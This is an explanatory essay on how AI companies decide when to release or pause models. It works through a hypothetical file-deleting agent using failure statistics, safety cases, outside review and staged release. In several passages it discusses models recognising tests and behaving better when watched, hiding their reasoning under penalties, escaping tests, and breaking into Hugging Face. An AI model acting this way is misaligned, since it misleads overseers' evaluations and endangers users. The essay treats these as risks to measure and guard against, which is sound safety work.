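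Employees still at OpenAI have more to lose. In early October the company dismissed three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist until July, agreed that researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets. But he objected that OpenAI had not explained what kind of information could justify such a drastic step, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers were dismissed for breaching security or for raising concerns about safety.

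In November, more than two dozen people anonymously described a dispute over unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

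OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later it announced its delay. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the article named none of the employees and included no response from executives to the charge about profits.

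Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are not a random sample, and colleagues who were content had less reason to call a reporter. Named people support part of the account. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The claim that control is falling behind capability is therefore well supported, but the prediction that executives will put profits first still rests on unnamed sources whom readers cannot question.

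### Limits that depend on rivals

AI companies have tried to set limits early by defining capability thresholds. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its highest level, "critical", until it can build better controls, according to Nolan. In July, some outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm this. A capability threshold restrains a company only if someone measures the capability in time and is willing to report the result.

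Both companies have also made their limits depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

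OpenAI's provision makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous instructions from one company's model, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. The reasoning doesn't work for accidents, because an agent that escapes from OpenAI's tests can do damage whether or not another company's agent has also escaped. A rival's carelessness adds to the risk and gives OpenAI no reason to accept more of its own.

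Anthropic's provision also limits how long a required pause can last. If the company stops while three months ahead of a rival, and the rival continues at its usual speed, the lead is gone after three months. The policy then no longer requires a pause, even if the safeguards are still missing. In Anthropic's defence, a promise to pause isn't worth much if nobody expects the company to keep it when it is behind, and stating the exception in advance is more honest. The company can also pause when its policy doesn't require it to.

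A limit of this kind is hard for employees to use. An engineer can show that a safeguard is missing, but she probably doesn't know what a competitor has built or how far behind it is. Executives can always reply that a rival is close. Britain's safety regulator avoids this problem by not letting a company's commercial position lower the standard, so a factory owner can't justify removing a guard by pointing out that another factory has none.

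### Whether waiting only helps a less careful rival

The usual defence of a fast release is that someone will build the technology anyway, so it had better be someone careful. Amodei makes a version of this argument in the essay announcing Anthropic's delay. He rejects a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he still thinks the industry should slow down.

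Some rivals do appear to be less careful. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests in the accompanying document. DeepSeek may have run tests and kept the results private, and this model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But anyone could download it and remove its guardrails, and nobody could recall it. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thinks such releases strengthen the argument for American companies to cut corners too.

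A rival's carelessness is not enough to justify an early release, however. Suppose a company's new model has a 3% chance of causing a serious accident if it is released now, and a 1% chance after six more weeks of tests. A rival's model has a 5% chance either way. The chance of at least one accident is about 8% (1 − 0.97 × 0.95) if the company releases now and about 6% if it waits. Waiting reduces the overall risk even though the rival's model is more dangerous in both cases.

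For the early release to be safer, it would have to reduce the rival's risk from 5% to about 3%. That could happen if customers chose the more careful company's model over the rival's, or if the more careful company used its lead to raise standards for everyone. But an early release could also increase the rival's risk by making it hurry. Anyone who relies on the argument should therefore explain how the release would make the rival safer, since the rival's carelessness alone doesn't justify releasing early.

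Even a good argument for an early release does not justify hiding how little testing a company has done. Executives need accurate test results to weigh competition against danger, and the public needs the same results to judge their decision.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone slowed down. If that is right, promises to slow down won't hold without penalties for breaking them. But some companies may prefer to slow down as long as their rivals do too, in which case they would need only a reliable way to check on each other.

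In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It says that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to slow AI progress deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

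According to the statement, competition makes it hard for one company to stop alone, but this is a problem to solve rather than a reason to race. A shared limit could protect a cautious company from its competitors, much as Davis thinks a shared code protects an engineer who refuses to approve something dangerous.

A company can act before such tools exist. OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped important work without an agreement. Their pauses show that a leading company can withstand a delay of some weeks, but not that it could withstand a delay of a year.

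### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a way to measure how far companies have gone. Developers would agree not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, as Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers usually work with its logarithm:

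log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. OpenAI's score has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token has risen from about 37% to at least 45%. Mathematical and cybersecurity skills emerged during this seemingly modest change.

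The measure is attractive because a company can calculate it without knowing which dangerous skills to test for. Pachocki himself lists several of its weaknesses in a passage reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Companies use different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small improvements near it may bring large gains in ability.

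The most serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure reasoning. Models can now work through a problem in writing before they answer, which makes them far more capable without improving their perplexity score. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more dangerous. Pachocki would also use other measurements, which would have to account for reasoning.

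He has not proposed a first limit or a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea and linked it to the White House accord that six companies signed in September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that broke a common limit might lose only its rivals' trust.

Amodei wants the rules in law. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. A law could do more than a shared score to stop American companies from undercutting each other. It would not bind DeepSeek's developers in China, which is why "Pacing the Frontier" calls for an international effort.

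### Whether AI companies are repeating NASA's drift

Barkett and colleagues apply the concept of normalization of deviance to AI companies. They identify four mechanisms behind the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, and argue that all four are now operating in AI.

| Mechanism | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI | How well the events of 2024 to 2026 fit |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, and people who want caution have to prove their case | Shorter tests fit, but the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra does not |
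| False assurance from past success | Each uneventful release makes the next one easier to approve | This fits worse since July 2026, because the companies no longer have an uneventful record |
| Structural secrecy | Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases | Some resignations fit, but researchers' concerns did reach those who delayed GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own limits | This fits well, since outside testers depend on voluntary access |

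The comparison helps in deciding what to look for, but all three cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often these mechanisms lead to one. Starliner's return without a crew is an example of a safe decision made under schedule pressure, and a fair test would need many more such examples.

Barkett and colleagues also claim that the mechanisms appeared "singly" in the earlier disasters but appear together in AI. This contradicts their own case studies, in which they blame both production pressure and false assurance for the Challenger launch, and both competition and weak oversight for the 737 MAX. The combination may still be dangerous even though it isn't new.

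They are more careful about the AI evidence, acknowledging that resignations and policy changes are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, and that AI researchers are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. To distinguish learning from drift, they propose looking at what prompts each policy change. A company that is learning would change its rules in response to new safety information, while one that is drifting would loosen them in response to competition.

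By that test, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's provisions about rivals look like drift because they loosen a limit when a competitor is close or careless. OpenAI's pauses look like learning because they followed accidents and signs of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's November delay tightened its practice, though no incident had preceded it. A company can both loosen and tighten its practice within a year, as Anthropic did, so one label is unlikely to fit its whole history.

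Barkett and colleagues do not discuss the pauses. The pauses count against their thesis but do not refute it, because NASA also worked on the shuttle's foam for a while before accepting foam loss again. The reasons for restarting will be better evidence than the pauses. If OpenAI and Anthropic resume because their safeguards have passed tests they set beforehand, they will have done what NASA did not. The case for drift will be much stronger than it is now if they resume because a rival has caught up.

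## Deciding on a release date in an AI team

Suppose a team has built an AI agent that tidies people's files. The team counts it as a harmful failure when the agent deletes a file the user wanted to keep. Before testing began, the company decided to release the agent only if harmful failures occurred in at most 0.1% of uses. The team planned to run 3,000 trials over 30 days, but a bug delayed the start. By the Friday before the announced release, it has run 300 trials in three days and seen no harmful failures. The company expects a million uses a day from Monday.

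The team can work through seven steps:

1. Restate the limit.
2. List what each remaining test would show.
3. Work out what the team can claim without those tests.
4. Ask someone outside the release chain to review the claim.
5. Choose between a delay, a narrower release and a full release.
6. Record any dissent and the answer to it.
7. Set the conditions for withdrawing the product and for bringing it back.

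A team that starts with the fifth step will be tempted to write a claim that fits its choice.

### Restating the limit

The team should copy the limit from the original record and check that everyone reads it the same way. A manager might read a limit of "0.1% of uses" as 0.1% of files. If a typical use involves 200 files, an agent that wrongly deletes one file in 1,000 would delete at least one file wrongly in about 18% of uses (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The team also has to agree on whether overwriting a file with a blank one counts as deleting it.

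Vague wording is hard to repair after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity refers to models that find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that this wording left room for dispute. Someone could argue, for example, that a model had found only some kinds of flaw.

A team that sets a limit should also decide when to check it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they set conditions for halting deployment and specified when to run evaluations, typically during training and before and after deployment.

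### What the missing tests would show

On Friday, the team lists the tests it has not finished.

| Remaining test | Time needed | What the team would learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 more ordinary trials | 27 days | Whether it can rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, instead of only above 1% |
| 200 trials on shared drives | 2 days | Whether the agent deletes files in folders that several people use, which the first 300 trials left out |
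| Restoring deleted files from a backup | 1 day | Whether users can recover from a failure |
| Trials with instructions hidden in documents | 5 days | Whether an outsider can trick the agent into deleting files |

A shorter test can be more useful than the longest one. The shared-drive and backup tests would take three days in total, and either could reveal a serious fault. A manager who refuses to delay the release by a month might agree to a three-day delay.

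The team should also ask whether spending more money would shorten the testing. With enough extra computers and reviewers to run 1,000 trials a day, it could finish the ordinary trials in under three days. The company could then compare the cost of the reviewers with the cost of a delay, and would have no reason to change the limit.

Rescheduling tests can create new dangers. Kroll and colleagues recount that, before the Chernobyl disaster, the plant postponed a safety test for many hours to keep supplying factories that were trying to meet their quarterly quotas. The late shift did not recognise the hazard this delay had created. Similarly, weekend reviewers who don't know which files a test user needs could miss a harmful deletion.

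### The rule of three

The team can calculate how much its 300 clean trials show. Suppose the agent fails harmfully in a fraction p of uses. One trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the team rules out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out is therefore the solution to:

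(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials, the team can rule out a failure rate above about 1%. After 3,000, it could rule out a rate above about 0.1%. At a million uses a day, the first limit allows up to 10,000 harmful failures a day and the second up to 1,000.

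These figures are upper limits, so the agent may be much safer than they suggest. But "95% confidence" doesn't mean a 95% chance that the agent is safe. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, five times the company's limit, would have a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but almost no chance of completing 3,000. The shorter test would probably reveal a very high failure rate, but it could easily miss a lower one that still exceeds the company's limit.

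The team should also decide in advance what to do if it sees a failure. With one failure in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. One failure in 3,000 trials would put the limit at about 0.16%, and the team would need roughly 4,750 trials in total, without a second failure, to bring it back to 0.1%. If the team changes the agent to fix the problem, someone has to justify counting the earlier trials, which tested a different agent.

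### Where the sum breaks down

The rule of three applies to real users only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose 5% of real uses involve shared drives, and the agent wrongly deletes something in one in ten of those. It would do harm in 0.5% of all uses, or 5,000 a day, yet the team could run 3,000 or more trials on private folders without seeing a failure. If the team ran 200 trials on shared drives without a failure, it could be fairly confident that the failure rate there was below about 1.5%, which is 0.075% of all uses.

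The trials must also be independent of one another. Suppose the team wrote 100 different tasks and made 30 versions of each by changing the file names. If the agent always handles every version of a task in the same way, 3,000 trials contain no more information than 100, and the upper limit is 3%, not 0.1%. Usually the versions will be similar but not identical. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this:

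effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of versions of each task, and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 versions of each task and r = 0.1, the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 770 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.4%. A team that has seen no failures can't estimate r from its trials, so it should write more tasks instead of more versions.

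The hardest problem is that a model may detect a test and behave more carefully. Suppose the agent detects 60% of the trials as tests and never deletes anything in those. Only the other 1,200 of the 3,000 trials would then be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit would be 0.25%. If the agent detected every test, even a million trials without a deletion would show only that it behaves well when tested.

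OpenAI wants developers to measure how often models recognise that they are being tested and to set levels at which such recognition blocks further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also advises against giving automated graders access to a model's step-by-step reasoning during training. Penalising suspicious reasoning could teach the model to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the team should treat any count of recognised tests as a minimum.

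### Safety cases and the burden of proof

In a safety case, a team must state these assumptions as part of a structured argument. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early paper arguing that AI developers, too, should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

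The file team's main claim would be that the agent harms no more than 0.1% of uses. That claim depends on four others:

- The team has run enough trials without a failure.
- The trials resemble real use.
- The trials are independent.
- The agent behaves the same way when it isn't in a test.

On Friday the first claim is false, because the team has run a tenth of the trials it needs. The second is also false, because the team has left out shared drives. The team hasn't checked the other two.

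A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, because any missing evidence leaves a gap in their argument. To justify launching Challenger with a safety case, managers would have needed evidence that the booster joints would seal at 29°F.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models gain unexpected abilities as they improve.

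*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how the process is meant to work. Another member of the team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the safety case and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every training run that relies on that case.

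The September guidelines cover training, so they would not apply to the file agent's release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, goes further by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that in December OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a common capability limit. They did not specify who would enforce this.

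### Criticisms of safety cases

Critics doubt that anyone can list all the ways an advanced AI system could cause harm. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that plans built from lists of worrying scenarios are "incomplete in potentially fatal ways". MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk to society and to halt any approach whose risk exceeds its benefits.

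Nobody knows how to estimate the risk from unforeseen dangers, so MIRI's alternative has the same problem. But the objection is still a good reason to trust some safety cases less than others. Most users can restore their files from a backup if the file team overlooks a type of failure, and the team can then correct the agent. There may be no way to undo the result if a developer overlooks a way for a powerful model to escape its control.

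In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's guidelines but thinks that even following all of them would not make a sufficiently advanced AI safe. He also wants companies to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. Suppose the file agent tried to delete a file the user needed in six of the 300 trials, and the test computer refused permission each time. The team would record no deletions, even though the agent made a dangerous choice in 2% of trials and only the permission system kept the files safe.

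A safety case can also become a formality. Kroll and colleagues say that documents about AI systems can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase from Michael Power's work on auditing, and that a large volume of irrelevant or incorrect documents can be worse than none. A manager could attach 80 pages of successful tests to the file agent's safety case and mention the missing shared-drive trials on page 74. A reviewer who has only the weekend might never reach that page. The file team should therefore use the first page to list what it has not tested.

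### Review by someone outside the release chain

People who want to meet the date should not be the only judges of whether the evidence is good enough. At NASA, technical authorities make this judgment. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework", and that publishing more information won't solve the problem because many details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to have access to these details and choose their own measures, instead of only confirming the company's results.

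In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

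A four-month assessment can't start on the Friday before a release. At this stage, the file team could ask an experienced engineer from another product, whose bonus and promotion don't depend on the date. She should receive the raw results, the list of unfinished tests and a one-page claim such as this:

> In 300 trials on private folders, the agent deleted nothing that the user wanted to keep. This is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, which is ten times our limit. We have not tested the agent on shared drives, tried restoring files from a backup, or checked whether the agent can tell when it is being tested.

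The engineer who judges the risk should be able to withhold consent to the release, and the company should name in advance the one person who can overrule her. Her conclusion should also expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. If the team gives the agent access to email in March, the team should not rely on a review done when the agent could only open folders.

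### Choosing between delay, a narrower release and full release

The claim does not support a full release on Monday, because the company's limit is 0.1% and the tests can't rule out 1%. The team can still offer several options.

| Option | Uses a day | Highest failure rate consistent with the trials | Harmful failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release on Monday | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
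| Release to volunteers on Monday | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Release to everyone on Monday, with deletion switched off | 1,000,000 | Not applicable | None, if the block works |
| Full release after 27 more days of clean trials | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A smaller release reduces the number of failures but not the risk to each user. A volunteer could still face a 1% chance of losing a file every time she uses the agent. The company can justify this only if she knows the risk, has a backup and can refuse. Her colleagues have not agreed to the risk, so she should not use the agent on shared drives. Since the company's limit applies to every release, the people who set it would also have to approve the exception.

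Removing a dangerous function lowers the risk to each user as well as the total harm. If the agent can sort and rename files but not delete them, most customers get most of the product on the announced day. The team would still need to check that the block works, because an agent that can't delete a file might overwrite it or move it where nobody will find it.

The best plan for this team is to release the file agent on Monday with deletion switched off, once it has tested the block, and let volunteers try deletion on their own folders while the trials continue. If it can't make the block work, it should delay the release. A delay also has drawbacks, but the company can't use the ALARP test to justify exceeding a maximum level of risk it has already set. A rival's launch on the same day doesn't justify it either, because it would not make the file agent safer.

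### Staged release and its critics

In a staged release, a company gives a product to a few people first and expands access as the evidence improves. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to select partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Developers can apply the same idea to training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards.

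Staging produces evidence quickly. The volunteers would use the file agent 10,000 times on the first day, over three times as many as in the whole test plan. They would also use it on real folders, and the agent would have less reason to suspect a test. If they reported no harmful failures, the upper limit on the rate of such failures would fall to 0.03%.

That figure holds only if the volunteers notice every failure. If they notice half, the figure is 0.06%, and if they notice one in ten, it is 0.3%, which is above the company's limit. A user may not miss a deleted tax record until the following year. The team could improve its evidence by keeping a copy of every deleted file and asking a sample of volunteers to check a list of them each evening. Volunteers may also be more careful than other users, so a week without failures would not show how the agent behaves in a crowded office.

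David Robinson objects that OpenAI's iterative deployment guarantees periodic failures. This objection is weak when applied to the file agent's volunteer stage, because failures there are small, most are reversible and the users have agreed to the risk. It is much stronger for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because one successful attack by an early user could be a disaster. Releasing in stages doesn't help at all once anyone can download the model.

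A company can also expose the public to risk before the first stage begins. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests. Internal use carries risks too, because employees may give a model access to the internet, their messages and the company's code. For the most capable models, a team should make a safety case before each stage, including the first internal one.

### Recording dissent so that someone can use it

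Suppose one engineer on the file team opposes even the volunteer stage because she thinks the agent recognises the tests. The team should record her reason, what evidence would change her mind and who answered her. It can then turn her worry into a prediction that the agent will delete more files for volunteers than it did in trials, and monitor whether that happens.

Assigning somebody to disagree may help less than it seems. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the others saw it as a formality. OpenAI's dissent reports could have this problem, since a team member has to write one whether or not she has doubts. But the training team must reply in writing, which gives a serious objection more weight than a remark in a meeting. The reports could work better if a company let people with real doubts volunteer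 to write them.

Another option is a premortem, in which team members imagine that the project has already failed and suggest why. It lets people mention doubts without appearing disloyal. If the file team had held one before writing its tests, somebody might have thought of shared drives.

The record should be traceable, so that an investigator can work back from what the system did to the decision that allowed it. Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools save every version of the code automatically, while developers record changes to a system's goals and requirements haphazardly, if at all. A future engineer on the file team could easily find when deletion was switched on, but not why anyone thought 300 trials were enough. The team can fix this by linking the release to the limit, the one-page claim, the reviewer's answer and the dissent.

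Kroll and colleagues warn that such records don't make a system safe by themselves, and that the claim that documents about AI reduce risk still needs testing. They expect documents to help only if people use them while making decisions. An objection that led to a change, such as the decision to keep volunteers off shared drives, is one sign that a team is using them this way.

### When to withdraw the product

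The team should decide before Monday what would make it switch deletion off for the volunteers, because afterwards there will be users who like the feature and managers who have praised it. With 10,000 uses a day, an agent exactly at the 0.1% limit would cause 10 harmful failures a day on average, but chance would make some days better and others worse. Assuming that the failures are independent and that volunteers report them all, the first day's count would mean the following:

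| Failures on the first day | What the team can say at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The agent is within the limit |
| 5 to 15 | Neither |
| 16 or more | The agent is over the limit |

The outcome in the middle row depends on who has the burden of proof. The agent keeps running with 15 failures if objectors have to show that it is dangerous, but the people who want to continue must stop at five failures if they have to show that it is safe.

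An agent with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have five or more failures on over half of all days, so stopping at five would often be unnecessary. The team can reduce these unnecessary stops by judging a whole week's failures together. Over 70,000 uses, an agent at the limit would average 70 failures, and the team could show that its agent was within the limit if it had no more than about 55. An agent with half the limit's failure rate would average 35 and almost never exceed 55. The team might therefore stop at once after 16 failures in a day, and otherwise decide at the end of the week. Users would have to accept up to a week of uncertainty, which volunteers with backups can agree to but the public could not.

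OpenAI now uses a similar burden of proof for alerts during training and testing. Forlini (2026) reports that staff must pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. Such a control is of limited use if people take half an hour to decide whether to use it. At a million uses a day and a failure rate of 1%, the file agent would cause about 210 harmful failures in 30 minutes, compared with about four in 35 seconds.

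The team also needs a condition for bringing deletion back. In August, OpenAI kept many tasks involving its Astra models paused until it had moved them to systems that met a new security standard. A condition like this is better than a date because staff can't meet it just by waiting.

Before redeploying another model internally, OpenAI replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The file team should replay its own failures in the same way, but success would show only that it had fixed the faults it knew about. It should also run new trials that the people who made the repairs have not seen.

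### Which steps have been tested elsewhere

Most of these steps come from other industries, where the evidence for them varies.

| Step | Evidence from outside AI safety | Experience in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a launch limit in advance | Large online services do this and are very reliable | Companies have capability thresholds, but some depend on what rivals do |
| Outside review | NASA and financial auditing rely on it, though reviewers can lose their independence | OpenAI's four assessors have only just begun |
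| Staged release | Drug developers test new medicines on small groups first | Common, but mostly without published conditions for moving to the next stage |
| Recording dissent | Experiments suggest that genuine dissent works better than assigned dissent | OpenAI has introduced dissent reports but has not shown that they change decisions |
| Withdrawal | Offshore workers can stop a job, and only a named person can restart it | Companies have paused training, but withdrawing a product that millions use is harder |

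The evidence from online services is the closest to an AI team's situation. Kroll and colleagues describe how engineers and managers agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up that time, the company delays new features. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but they have to accept an investigation afterwards.

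Kroll and colleagues think this works because executives commit in advance to putting reliability ahead of a quick launch. It also helps that outages happen often enough for everyone to see whether the budget is realistic, and that they cost the company money. An AI company may go years without the disaster it most fears, and other people may suffer most of the harm when it comes. An error budget therefore suits the file agent's deletions much better than a model that could escape its developer's control.

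The US Navy has lost one submarine, the USS Scorpion, since it began a special programme to assure the quality of work on submarine hulls. Kroll and colleagues report that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner. The case is a warning about skipping checks, but the cause of the loss is still disputed, so it doesn't prove that the missing work would have saved the crew.

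Nobody has compared AI teams that follow all seven steps with teams that don't. Companies could start collecting evidence by recording which tests they skipped before each release and later checking whether those tests would have caught the failures users found.
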